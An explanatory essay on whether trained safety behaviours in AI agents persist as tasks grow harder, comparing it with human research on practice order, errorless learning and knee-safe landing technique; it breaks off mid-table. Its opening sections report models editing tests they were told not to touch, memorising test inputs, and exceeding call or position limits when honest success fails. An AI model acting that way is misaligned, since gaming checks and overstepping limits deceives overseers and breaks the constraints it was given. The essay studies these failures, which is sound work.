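# Do Safety Behaviors Learned on Easy Tasks Survive Progression to Harder Ones?

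## The question and the terms it needs

A safety behavior is an AI system's practice of following a stated constraint while it does a task. Examples include staying within its permissions, leaving tests unmodified and refusing harmful requests. Developers often train AI systems on easy tasks before hard ones. A system that follows its constraints after the easy stage may stop following them after the hard one, and the order of the stages may be part of the reason.

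Suppose a developer trains a system to repair software, starting with small bugs such as a function that returns the wrong date in leap years. Each bug comes with automated tests, which are short programs that run the function and compare its output with the right answer. The system has to change the function until the tests pass. It could also make them pass by editing the tests, but the developer forbids this. After several thousand small repairs, it leaves the test files alone in 98 out of 100 attempts. The developer then trains it on large repairs that span dozens of files, where an honest fix often fails and changing one line in a test file would immediately raise the score. The question is whether the system will still leave the tests alone.

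Models released in 2025 edited tests they had been told not to touch. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that a test contradicted the written specification, so any agent that passes must have cheated. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the specification calls for a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but one test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of impossible tasks drawn from real software projects. When Anthropic's Claude models cheated on that set, they mostly did so by editing the tests. All of these were finished models, so the rates don't show whether the models had learned the rule at an early stage of training and lost it at a later one.

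### Agents, rewards and penalties

The repair system is an AI agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents as AI systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world". Many consist of a language model and some surrounding software. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested a minimal version, in which the software only offers the model a set of tools, and the model either answers in words or calls one of them. The repair agent's tools would open files, edit them and run the tests.

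An agent chooses what to do according to its policy, which gives the probability of every possible next action in each situation. In a language model, numerical weights determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights. A trained-in rule such as "never edit the tests" exists as a low probability of changing certain files in certain situations. Because the rule isn't stored separately as text that later training would have to delete, any later adjustment of the weights can raise that probability. The developer may repeat the rule in the instructions for each task, but whether the agent follows instructions also depends on the weights.

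Developers adjust the weights in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example outputs, here records of good repairs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more probable. The reward for a repair could be the share of tests passed. Reinforcement learning is on-policy when it uses only outputs the model has just produced. On-policy training can therefore reward an agent for editing tests only if the agent sometimes edits them, and an agent that does so in 2% of its attempts will receive that reward many times over a long training run.

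A constraint is a condition on how the agent may do the work, and the reward may contain no trace of it. Capability training is training of this kind: it rewards or imitates task success and has no term for the constraint. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, sets out when the two conflict. There must be a way to finish the task within the constraint, and some attempt that breaks the constraint must earn more than the best attempt that respects it. The difference between those two best rewards is the reward gap. A developer can counter it with a penalty, so that the training reward becomes

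R − λ·I

where R is the task reward, I equals 1 if the agent broke the constraint at any point in the attempt and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose the best honest attempt at a large repair earns 0.6 and an attempt with edited tests earns 1.0. The gap is 0.4. With λ at 0.3, cheating still comes out ahead, 0.7 to 0.6. With λ at 0.5 honesty wins, 0.6 to 0.5. In general the best honest attempt wins exactly when λ exceeds the gap.

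Shen trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks with such a conflict. In one, the agent may call an outside service only up to an authorized limit, but extra calls get more work done. The starting model broke the limit in 27.1% of 48 attempts. A copy trained on task reward alone broke it in 75.0%, and a copy trained with a penalty weight of 1 broke it in 8.3%. On software-repair tasks, training on reward alone pushed the reported score close to its maximum while actual repair fell. Both copies came from the same starting model, so the experiment compares two kinds of training but does not test what happens when one follows the other.

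### What makes a task harder

Compared with a small repair, a large one usually takes more steps, an honest attempt at it is less likely to succeed, and it offers a larger reward for breaking the constraint. These three factors can vary independently, and they need not have the same effect on the violation rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent breaks the constraint.

A longer session can by itself make a model follow some rules less reliably. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a list of rules early in a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn but only 33% at the sixteenth, though it continued to include a required incident number every time. These rules concerned formatting, so the figures may not carry over to more important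 rules. But the model's weights did not change between those turns, so a rise in violations on longer tasks doesn't prove that training has erased anything.

"More steps" is a loose phrase. Gamage traced the failures to the amount of accumulated text and found almost no separate effect of the number of turns. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that task success fell with the number of dependent steps and did not recover when the experimenters shortened the text. Both may be right, because the first study measured obedience and the second measured competence.

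As tasks get larger, test scores also become a less reliable measure of whether the software works. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build programs ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, while a hidden set tested the same features combined in realistic use. The pass rate on visible tests exceeded the rate on hidden ones by at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but by as much as 100 points for programs above 25,000 lines. Part of this gap comes from deliberate gaming, including a "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, but part surely comes from honest failure to make the parts work together, which is not a violation.

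*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides a cleaner test of how the chance of honest success affects behavior. It gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when the experimenters had blocked that procedure. Describing the task as critical did not change the rate. The payoff had a separate effect. In versions where the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task.

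Outside such controlled comparisons, the respects tend to change together. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, had eight models manage a portfolio under a position limit for thirty periods. With a fixed return target, no model broke the limit. With a rising target, violations went from zero to an average of 87.5% as soon as the target exceeded what a trade within the limit could deliver. That step made honest success impossible and also made the violation worth more, and the experiment does not show which of the two caused the increase.

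Violations do not always increase with difficulty. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible tasks whose original versions had been easier, perhaps because an agent has to understand a complicated codebase before it can cheat in it. By contrast, *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of test-gaming, found less gaming among models that solved more problems, but could not rule out that the gaming had moved to harder tasks than the ones it used.

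### Persisting, degrading and unlearning

Suppose training reduced the share of attempts in which the repair agent edited tests from 30% to 2%. Later training on large repairs can leave the behavior in one of three conditions.

| Outcome | Before safety training | After safety training | After training on large repairs | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 30% | 2% | 2% | not needed |
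| Degrades | 30% | 2% | 15% | not part of the definition |
| Is unlearned | 30% | 2% | 30% | no faster than the first time |

The last column matters because a return to 30% doesn't show whether the earlier learning was lost entirely. If the agent gets back to 2% with far less training than it first needed, some of that learning remained. Psychologists call this effect savings.

All the rates in a row must come from the same kind of task. Suppose a developer measures 2% on small repairs, trains the agent on large ones, and then measures 15% on large repairs. The developer has changed both the agent's training and the task being measured, and the agent's rate on large repairs may already have been 15% before that training.

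An agent can violate a rule without having lost track of it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed rules in the files of simulated workplaces and pressed agents to finish their tasks. Almost all violations came after the agent had read the rule, and in most of the runs the researchers judged, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

### Orders of practice

The vocabulary for the order of training comes from research on how people learn movements. Czyż (2021), in *Variability of Practice, Information Processing, and Decision Making*, describes blocked practice as finishing all the trials of one skill before starting the next, and random practice as switching among skills in a rapidly changing order. Serial practice lies between them, with a fixed rotation. For three repair tasks, a date bug (A), a faulty file reader (B) and a broken login page (C), with three trials of each, the schedules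 could look like this:

| Order | Trials |
|---|---|
| Blocked | A A A B B B C C C |
| Serial | A B C A B C A B C |
| Random | B A C C A B A C B |

Mixing tasks when training AI models is usually called interleaved training. A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. It is also a blocked schedule if the developer finishes all the small repairs before the first large one, but not if the developer keeps some small repairs in the mix to the end.

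Acquisition is performance during training, retention is performance on the same task later, and transfer is performance on a new task. A training schedule can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. Random practice, for example, is said to hurt acquisition but help retention, which is called the contextual interference effect. For the repair agent, acquisition is the violation rate while it trains on small repairs, retention is the rate on small repairs after it has trained on large ones, and transfer is the rate on large repairs before it has trained on any. Unlike a person, a model does not forget just because time passes, since its weights do not change in storage. A retention test on a model is therefore informative only if the model has had other training in between.

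### Rules of different kinds

Leaving the tests alone is an example of not gaming a score. Refusing harmful requests and respecting permissions are different behaviors, and an agent may keep one while losing another. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that an agent with limited permissions usually ought to do the task and stay within its authority, which requires limiting the scope of its actions, whereas refusing means not acting at all. Gaming a score differs from both because it concerns whether the score reflects any work. An agent that exceeds its permissions may be doing real work, as Shen's agents did with their extra service calls.

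In practice, too, a model can show one of these behaviors and lack another. Gupta and colleagues gave five models the same harmful requests in plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Ling and colleagues tested eight models on single trading decisions. None breached the position limit when a user asked outright for a breach, but two breached it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a return target. Evidence that refusal survives some course of training is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat permissions or test files after that training.

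### How a rule can be lost

Suppose that after training on large repairs, the agent edits tests in 30% of them. This could have happened in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The agent may never have learned to apply the rule to hard tasks. It learned to leave test files alone in small projects, but that training did not determine what it would do in large ones. In that case, its violation rate on large repairs would have been high before it trained on any, and its violation rate on small repairs could stay at 2% throughout.

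Another possibility is that the agent did leave the tests alone in large projects at first, but editing them earned more reward than the penalty removed, so reinforcement learning made editing more likely. In that case, violations should increase during the training, fastest where editing has the largest reward advantage, and a large enough penalty should keep them low.

Later training might instead have overwritten the behavior, even if the hard tasks never rewarded cheating. For example, the developer might fine-tune the agent on flawless, honest repairs in projects that have no test files, and the weight changes that improve those repairs might disrupt the earlier ones that kept it from editing tests. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behavior when a neural network trains on something else. The usual sign is that the agent starts editing tests even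 in the small repairs, where it had learned not to.

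## Blocked and random practice in human motor learning

Psychologists have compared the orders in which people practice tasks for more than a century, mostly using movements such as sorting cards, pressing keys and hitting balls. Like AI systems, people who practice several tasks in turn may lose skill at the earlier ones, and psychologists have had to learn to distinguish that loss from a temporary effect of the practice schedule. Their results can't show how an AI system will behave.

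It is easy to confuse performance during practice with learning. Lee and Simon (2004), in *Contextual interference*, describe a 1919 experiment in which Pyle had two groups sort packs of 150 numbered cards into 30 compartments over thirty days. The blocked group used one arrangement of compartments for fifteen days and a new one for the next fifteen. The other group alternated between the two arrangements. The blocked group sorted faster throughout, except when it first met the new arrangement, and Pyle concluded that people should form one habit before starting the other.

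However, Pyle measured speed only during practice. Someone who has used one arrangement for ten days in a row sorts quickly partly because nothing has interfered, and may not sort as quickly a month later. In the early 1970s Schmidt argued that researchers should judge a practice schedule by later tests that everyone takes under the same conditions. Lee and Simon compare this to golf, where the point of practice is to play better on the course rather than on the driving range.

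### Shea and Morgan's experiment

In 1979 Shea and Morgan ran the experiment that made practice order a major topic in motor learning. When a colored light came on, the participant had to pick up a tennis ball, knock over three of six small wooden barriers and put the ball back, all as quickly as possible. The task had three versions, each with different barriers to hit. Shea and Morgan timed each trial from the signal to the end of the movement.

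Everyone completed 54 trials, 18 of each version, with the same feedback. The blocked group finished all 18 trials of one version before starting the next. The random group switched between versions unpredictably, with no more than two trials of the same version in a row and three trials of each version in every set of nine. Half of each group took a retention test after ten minutes and the other half after ten days. Both halves performed the three versions once in a blocked order and once in a random order.

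During practice, the blocked group was faster and improved more. But in the retention tests, according to Lee and Simon, the random group was faster after both delays and in both test orders.

Testing in both orders matters because people tend to do well when a test resembles their practice. If Shea and Morgan had used only a random test, the random group might have been faster just because it was used to switching. A blocked test gives that advantage to the blocked group, but the random group was still faster on it. So familiarity with the test can't be the whole explanation, though it probably contributed. The slowest times came from people who had practiced in blocks and took the test in random order, as Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) note in *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning*. Shea and Morgan stated the retention benefit more narrowly, for tests in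 an order that differed from the learner's practice.

This precaution applies differently to AI. If a model starts every test task with an empty context and fixed weights, the order of the test tasks doesn't affect it. But an agent whose training has just ended with a long block of large repairs may score better on large repairs than on small ones, so a fair comparison of two training orders would test both agents on both sizes.

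Shea and Morgan also tested transfer, using new versions of the task that were at least as complex as the practiced ones. The random group did better here too, most clearly on the most complex version. This test is the closest part of the experiment to the repair agent's move from small repairs to large ones. But the participants had nothing to gain from breaking a rule, so the result concerns only whether a skill carries over.

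Lee and Simon also point out a flaw in how Shea and Morgan plotted the practice results. The first point on their graph averaged the first three trials of each version. For the random group, those trials all came early in practice, but for the blocked group they were trials 1 to 3, 19 to 21 and 37 to 39. The averaging hid any trouble the blocked group had when it changed versions. When Lee and Simon plotted every trial from a similar experiment in order, the blocked group's times rose sharply at trials 19 and 37. Similarly, a developer who averaged an agent's violation rate across training stages could miss a jump at the start of each stage.

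### Why random practice might help

Shea and Morgan's own explanation was elaboration, an idea they took from Battig, who had first described the effect in verbal learning. In random practice, a person starting one version of the task still has another version in mind and has to notice how the two differ to avoid mixing them up. For example, perhaps both begin with the same barrier but end with different ones. Making these comparisons slows people down during practice but leaves a richer and more distinct memory of each version. It also trains them to pick out the features that matter in a new task, which would explain the better transfer. In blocked practice, people have little need for such comparisons after the first few trials of a block.

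Lee and Magill proposed a different account in 1983, known as forgetting and reconstruction. Before each movement, a person prepares a plan of action and holds it in working memory. In random practice, the next trial usually needs a different plan, which pushes out the previous one. When the earlier version comes up again, the person has to retrieve its plan from long-term memory or rebuild it. This slows the trials, but a retention test requires the same kind of retrieval. In blocked practice, a person can build the plan once and reuse it for 18 trials, so they get much more practice at carrying it out than at constructing it.

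Experiments could separate these accounts, because elaboration requires people to hold two tasks in mind together, while reconstruction requires them to have forgotten the earlier plan. People could practice a single movement and count backwards between trials. If the counting makes them forget the plan, they must rebuild it each time, but they have no second movement to compare it with. Better retention would then favor reconstruction. Elaboration would be favored if blocked learners retained more after describing how the versions differ, while still keeping their current plan in mind. Lee and Simon think both accounts could be right, since someone who has just rebuilt one plan can compare it with the plan it replaced.

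Retroactive inhibition, also called retroactive interference, would explain the same results without any benefit from mixing. Later learning weakens the memory of earlier learning, as when learning a friend's new phone number makes the old one harder to recall. Someone who practices tasks A, B and C in blocks learns two more tasks after A and none after C. If inhibition is the cause, they should remember A worst, and C about as well as someone who practiced in random order. The average difference between the groups would then come from weaker memory of the tasks practiced early. Overwriting in a neural network is the counterpart of this effect, and in a 1992 simulation by Horak, a network trained in blocks ended up better at the later patterns than at the earlier ones.

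The difference between blocked and random learners disappeared when Shea and Titzer gave people a reminder trial before the test. This is evidence for inhibition, but it also fits reconstruction, because a reminder supplies the plan that blocked learners would otherwise have to rebuild.

Thürer, Gedemer and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Interference Effect Is Independent of Retroactive Inhibition*, tested the idea more directly. They had 48 people move a robotic handle toward targets while the robot pushed their hand off course with one of three strengths of force. The participants had to learn to compensate, and the error was the greatest distance by which the hand strayed from a straight line. Each person made 540 practice movements, in one of four groups of twelve:

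| Group | Practice | Order of the test the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, same order | 180 movements at each strength in turn | Same order as practice, oldest strength first |
| Blocked, reversed order | 180 movements at each strength in turn | Reverse order, most recent strength first |
| Random | Strength changed from movement to movement | Began with the middle strength |
| Constant | One strength throughout | Began with the practiced strength |

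The test consisted of six movements at each strength. If inhibition explained the disadvantage of blocked practice, the same-order group, which began the test with the strength it had practiced first, should have done clearly worse at the start than the reversed-order group, which began with the strength it had practiced last. It did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.36). The random group retained more of its practice performance than the reversed-order group did (p = 0.03), and its advantage over the same-order group fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Thürer and colleagues concluded that inhibition does not explain the benefit of random practice.

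That conclusion is too strong for the data. With only twelve people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate inhibition. Adjusting to a force is also different from learning a new skill, and some earlier experiments on skills found signs of inhibition.

A more serious problem is that Thürer and colleagues measured retention as the change in error between the end of practice and the test. The random group had larger errors at the end of practice, when the force was still changing from one movement to the next, so its performance had less room to decline. Measured by test error alone, the random group did no better than the group that had practiced only one strength (p = 0.68) and showed no clear advantage over the blocked groups. Thürer and colleagues acknowledge that their result may partly reflect the random group's poor practice scores.

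The same problem exists in AI experiments. Suppose one agent's violation rate rises from 2% to 12% during later training and another's rises from 10% to 12%. The second agent's rate rose less, but both agents end up breaking the rule equally often. Comparisons of training orders should therefore report the final rates as well as the changes.

### How large the benefit is

Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments. To put different tasks on one scale, they use the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means that the average learner given random practice does better than about 69% of those given blocked practice. Figures below are positive when random practice did better.

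In *Contextual Interference*, Brady (2004) collected 139 estimates from 61 studies of retention and transfer. The average effect was 0.38, but it was 0.57 in basic laboratory research and only 0.19 in applied research, which tested typical sports skills in field settings. Adults benefited more than younger learners, with an average effect of 0.50 against about 0.10. Most of the studies were too small to be conclusive on their own. Brady calculated that they had, on average, a 43% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4, so a single study that found no benefit is weak evidence that none exists.

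Two decades later, Czyż and colleagues pooled 54 studies of retention with 2,068 participants, counting only tests given at least a day after practice. A companion paper, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024), pooled 34 studies of transfer with 1,421 participants. The table gives the estimates from both papers with 95% confidence intervals.

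| Studies | Retention | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 (0.33 to 0.93) | 0.55 (0.25 to 0.86) |
| Laboratory | 0.92 (0.48 to 1.36) | 0.75 (0.26 to 1.25) |
| Applied | 0.23 (−0.16 to 0.62) | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.69) |
| Under 18 | 0.02 (−0.90 to 0.94) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.53) |
| Adults under 60 | 0.63 (0.30 to 0.96) | 0.54 (0.16 to 0.92) |
| 60 and over | 1.45 (0.55 to 2.35) | 1.28 (−0.34 to 2.90) |

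The abstract of the transfer paper gives the applied figure as 0.34 instead of 0.37. It also describes the effect in older adults as significant, although the interval includes zero.

Neither estimate from applied studies is statistically significant, so random practice may have no benefit in applied settings or a medium one. It is also uncertain whether random practice helps less in applied settings than in the laboratory, because the difference between the two was significant for retention (p = 0.03) but not for transfer (p = 0.25).

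The age differences are even harder to interpret. All the retention studies of older adults took place in laboratories, while 400 of the 418 participants under 18 were in applied studies, so the effect of age can't be separated from that of the setting. Brady's data help a little, because adults still showed a larger benefit than younger learners within applied research alone (0.35 against about 0.10).

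Researchers have suggested several reasons why the benefit of random practice might shrink outside the laboratory. Laboratory tasks tend to be simple movements that mainly test memory, and people master them quickly. A complex sports skill may already be so demanding that constant switching overloads the learner. Field studies may also miss a real difference because their measures can be coarser, such as counting how many balls went in rather than timing a movement in milliseconds.

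The pooled effects also depend on a few extreme results. When Czyż and colleagues removed ten outliers from the 194 retention estimates, the overall effect fell from 0.63 to 0.43. Removing three outliers from the applied studies lowered the applied effect from 0.23 to −0.01. But a different statistical model, which first averaged the results within each study, gave a significant applied effect of 0.30 without outliers. For transfer, removing two outliers reduced the applied effect to 0.11.

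Czyż and colleagues also rated most of the underlying studies as weak, with only three of the 54 retention studies and two of the 34 transfer studies rated any better. Of the 59 studies in their wider retention review, 56 did not report whether the people scoring the tests knew which schedule a participant had followed. The reviewers considered leaving out the weak studies, but almost nothing would have remained.

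### The dispute over sport

In a 2023 meta-analysis of sports practice, Ammar and colleagues called the benefit of contextual interference a myth. They found a transfer effect of 0.243, which favored random practice but was not significant. In a reply to critics, *Advancing Contextual Interference* (Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025), they maintain that there is too little evidence to recommend random practice in general, particularly in applied settings.

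Czyż and colleagues object that the 2023 review did not search EBSCO, a service that includes major psychology and sports databases, and did not explain how it handled multiple results from the same participants, which are not independent evidence. They also object that the review was not preregistered. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to change their criteria after seeing the results.

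Ammar and colleagues reply that they searched five heavily overlapping databases, and that the three studies they were accused of missing would have changed little. One had found no difference between schedules, one did not meet their criteria and one had only five people per group. They agree that preregistration is good practice but deny having changed their criteria. In return, they list applied studies that Czyż and colleagues left out, at least four of which had found no benefit for retention. Czyż and colleagues had given reasons for some of these exclusions, such as missing averages, but Ammar and colleagues say those values could be read off the published graphs.

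Their main objection is that if the random-practice group was already better before practice, its higher score on a later test is not evidence that the schedule helped. Ammar and colleagues excluded 25 studies that lacked evidence that the groups were equal at the start, whereas Czyż and colleagues kept such studies and compared only the later scores. Comparing only later scores is a weakness, especially with small groups. But when researchers assign people at random, chance differences should favor each schedule about equally often, so they would make the pooled estimate less precise without biasing it. The objection is stronger for studies that did not assign people at random, or if studies were more likely to be published when the random-practice group happened to start out better.

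Ammar and colleagues recommend analyzing changes in performance instead. Subtracting a pre-practice score is a sensible way to deal with unequal groups. They also suggest measuring retention relative to performance in practice, but this can favor random practice for the reason Thürer's experiment illustrates.

The two teams also disagree about what counts as a fair comparison. Ammar and colleagues included a study in which one group practiced a single basketball shot from one place while the other varied its shots. They argue that repeating one task is a form of low interference, and note that Czyż and colleagues had listed "repetitive practice" in their own criteria. But comparisons of blocked and random practice are meant to test whether order matters when both groups practice the same tasks. A study that compares practicing one task with practicing several can't show that.

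The two teams draw different conclusions about sport from similar estimates. Both put the transfer effect between about 0.2 and 0.4 in favor of random practice, and neither found it significant. Ammar and colleagues are right that this does not justify general advice to coaches. They also fairly criticize the other team for calling the effect "a robust phenomenon in motor learning" without limiting the claim to laboratories. But a small, uncertain benefit is not evidence that the effect is a myth. The laboratory estimates are considerably larger, though they too rest on mostly weak studies.

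### Two trials from 2025

In *Contextual interference effects on volleyball serve acquisition* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 60 physical-education students learned three kinds of serve. Each student made 540 practice serves in twelve sessions over six weeks. The blocked group spent four sessions on each serve, and the random group practiced all three in every session. A mixed group spent three sessions on each serve in turn, then practiced all three together in the last three.

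The blocked group did best in the test of initial learning, the random group on transfer, and the mixed group on long-term retention. Brady had earlier found that fully random practice produced better retention than mixed schedules overall, though not in applied settings. Qu and colleagues gave each student only five attempts at each serve in a test, so a few lucky or unlucky balls could noticeably change a score. Their mixed schedule differed from the random one both in beginning with long blocks and in ending with mixed practice, and it is unclear from the trial which of these helped.

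Shamshiri, Fazeli and Nazemzadegan (2025), in *Effect of Contextual Interference and Differential Learning on Motor Skill Development*, studied the basketball jump shot in 84 female novices with an average age of 16. Six groups of twelve each took 162 practice shots over three days, and a seventh was the control. Three of the practice groups shot from different distances in a blocked, random or gradually more mixed order. The other three used differential learning, in which players deliberately vary how they move, for example by changing their body position.

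The players who varied distance in blocks were the most accurate during practice, but the differential learning groups did better three days later on shots from a new distance. The advantage of blocked practice during training is familiar, but in this trial better transfer followed variation in the movement itself rather than a random order of distances. Shamshiri and colleagues scored each shot by whether the ball went in and what it touched on the way, so technique affected the score only through where the ball went.

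## Whether athletes keep safe technique as tasks get harder

An agent that moves from small repairs to large ones meets its tasks in order of difficulty, but most experiments on blocked and random practice don't arrange tasks that way. Two other lines of research on people come closer. In one, researchers test whether practicing tasks from easy to hard makes a skill more robust. In the other, they teach people to protect their knees or avoid a fall, then test them on movements they haven't practiced.

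### Matching difficulty to the learner

Guadagnoli and Lee's *Challenge Point* (2004), a widely cited account of how hard practice should be, distinguishes a task's nominal difficulty, which is the same for everyone, from its functional difficulty, which depends on who is doing it and under what conditions. A two-meter putt is functionally harder for a beginner than for a professional. Random practice also makes the putt functionally harder without changing its length.

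On this account, people learn from information they did not expect. A task that is too easy teaches them nothing because every attempt turns out as predicted, while one that is too hard produces more information than they can use. So as functional difficulty rises, performance during practice keeps falling, while learning increases and then decreases. Learning should peak where performance has begun to slip but has not collapsed. Hodges and Lohse (2021), in *An extended challenge-based framework for practice design in sports coaching*, explain that this point moves as people improve, because a skilled player already knows what will happen on an easy shot. A coach who wants to keep practice near that point has to raise the difficulty over time, which amounts to a curriculum.

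*Contextual Interference in Complex Bimanual Skill Learning Leads to Better Skill Persistence* (Pauwels, Swinnen and Beets, 2014) reports an experiment that fits this account. Participants spent three days learning to move their two hands at different rates, in three different ratios. Those who practiced the ratios in random order did better on later tests, except on the most difficult ratio. Perhaps random practice raised the difficulty of an already hard task past the useful level. But researchers can't use the framework to calculate that level in advance, so they can explain almost any failure of random practice afterwards by saying the task was too hard.

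Hodges and Lohse add that difficulty in practice is most useful when it resembles the difficulty of the real task. Practicing at speed, for example, probably helps only if competition also limits the time to respond. They cite training in which athletes learned to anticipate an opponent's action from interrupted videos. The athletes got better at the video task, but there was little evidence that they improved under game-like conditions.

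Practice can also be made harder by gradually changing its order. In a golf experiment, sixty novices each hit 81 putts from three distances. The gradual group hit 27 in blocks, 27 in a fixed rotation and 27 in random order, and it did better on a later test than groups that practiced entirely in blocks or entirely at random. In a second experiment, 96 novices learned three basketball passes, and the gradual group again did best on both retention and transfer.

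The gradual group beat the random group despite doing only a third as many trials in random order, so the blocked start seems to have helped. But neither experiment had a group that went from random to blocked, so the benefit may have come from using several schedules in any order. Also, the switching increased as practice went on, but the putts did not get longer.

### Learning with few mistakes

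In *The implicit benefit of learning without errors*, Maxwell, Masters and colleagues (2001) compared practice that went from easy to hard with practice that went from hard to easy. One group of novice golfers began putting 25 cm from the hole and moved back in steps to 200 cm. Another began at 200 cm and moved closer. Both groups practiced from the same distances, so the comparison isolates the effect of order. Golfers who start close miss very few putts early on, which psychologists call errorless learning.

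The theory is that people who miss try to work out why. They form rules about their movements, perhaps about keeping the wrists still, and use working memory to apply them. A second mental task competes for that memory and should disrupt their putting. People who rarely miss have less reason to form rules, so their putting should hold up better. Maxwell and colleagues tested this by giving the golfers a second mental task while they putted. The near-to-far group putted as well as before, and the far-to-near group got worse.

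If the result is sound, two people can look equally skilled until something else demands their attention. The wider evidence is weaker. Kal, Prosée and colleagues (2018), in *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, reviewed 25 trials with 1,040 participants. The trials compared explicit teaching or error-filled practice with methods meant to limit conscious rule-making, such as errorless practice and teaching by analogy. Most of the 39 comparisons found no difference in how well people performed the movement while doing a second task.

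Kal and colleagues counted a comparison as strong support only if the group with less conscious learning did better during the second task and could state fewer rules. Nine comparisons met that standard, while two favored explicit teaching. Neither of Maxwell's experiments was among the nine. In the first, the near-to-far group putted better during the second task, but Kal and colleagues judged that the two groups did not differ significantly in the rules they could state. This weakens Maxwell's explanation more than it weakens the result.

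Of the 17 comparisons involving errorless practice, five found some advantage for it during a second task, eleven found none, and one did not report enough to tell. None favored the comparison group. These results would fit a modest benefit, which trials averaging only about 14 people per group could easily have missed. But few of the trials showed that their groups were equally skilled to begin with.

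Easy-to-hard practice does not seem to improve ordinary putting. In *Size Perception of a Sport Target as a Function of Practice Success*, Bianchi, Brillinger and Patterson (2022) repeated the two orders with twelve novices in each, and let a third group of twelve choose its own order. Everyone made 20 putts from each of eight distances. A day later, the near-to-far group holed an average of 15.7 out of 20 from 100 cm and 11.8 from 200 cm. The far-to-near group holed 15.8 and 10.6, and the groups did not differ significantly. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that asking everyone to predict and rate their own performance may have made the groups perform more alike. They did not add a second task, so they did not test Maxwell's main finding.

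There is also little sign that an easy start helps people adapt to a changed task. In *Probing the allocation of attention in implicit (motor) learning*, near-to-far and far-to-near learners switched to oddly shaped putters, and the switch affected both groups' putting equally. However, the near-to-far learners kept reacting just as fast to a separate signal, which suggests that their putting took less attention.

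Researchers still don't know why errorless practice would work. In *An examination of the cognitive and affective processes in errorless motor learning*, Capio, Tsang and colleagues (2025) note that no one had directly tested the proposed mental processes, and describe a trial meant to test them. One group throws at a target whose radius shrinks from 100 cm to 10 cm, while the other throws at the 10 cm target throughout. If the first group does better, the reason could be either the gradual increase in difficulty or having some practice on large targets. A developer who compared a curriculum of increasingly large repairs with training on large repairs alone couldn't tell these explanations apart either. Reversing the order of difficulty, as Maxwell and colleagues did, would separate them.

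### Safe landings and harder movements

The anterior cruciate ligament helps stabilize the knee. Athletes often tear it without touching anyone, when they land from a jump or change direction. Prevention programs therefore teach them to bend their hips and knees so that their muscles absorb more of the impact. Like leaving the tests alone, this restricts how the task is done, since an athlete can jump just as high and still land badly. But as in Shea and Morgan's experiment, the researchers offered no reward for breaking a rule. These studies can therefore suggest how a protective habit extends to new movements and how long it lasts, but not whether athletes would keep it if they were rewarded for dropping it.

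Benjaminse, Welling and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer of improved movement technique after receiving verbal external focus and video*, trained 20 men and 20 women who played recreational ball sports. The athletes jumped down from a box and then immediately jumped as high as they could. They made five baseline jumps, twenty practice jumps and five more at the end. Benjaminse and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups of ten:

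- The internal-focus group heard an instruction about the body: extend the knees as rapidly as possible after landing.
- The external-focus group heard an instruction about the effect of the movement: push as hard as possible off the ground.
- The video group watched the outline of an expert and tried to copy it.
- The control group received only the general instructions for the jump.

After any practice jump, athletes in the first three groups could ask for their score on the Landing Error Scoring System, a checklist where lower scores mean better technique. A week later, everyone repeated the jump landing without group instructions. The video group's average had fallen from 2.78 before practice to 1.96, and the external-focus group's from 3.08 to 2.34.

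The athletes then did a task they had not practiced, running and cutting sideways at 45 degrees without knowing the direction in advance. The table shows averages from the cut. The bend is how much further the joint flexed between the foot's first contact and the moment of greatest sideways load on the knee.

| Measure | Internal focus | External focus | Video | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee bend, men | 6.6° | 15.8° | 15.1° | 11.6° |
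| Knee bend, women | 6.0° | 11.0° | 16.7° | 7.3° |
| Hip bend, men | 3.7° | 3.0° | 5.1° | 5.1° |
| Hip bend, women | 0.6° | 1.3° | 7.0° | 2.7° |
| Sideways knee moment, men (Nm/kg) | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Sideways knee moment, women (Nm/kg) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Vertical ground force, men (N/kg) | 20.4 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| Vertical ground force, women (N/kg) | 18.8 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 17.5 |

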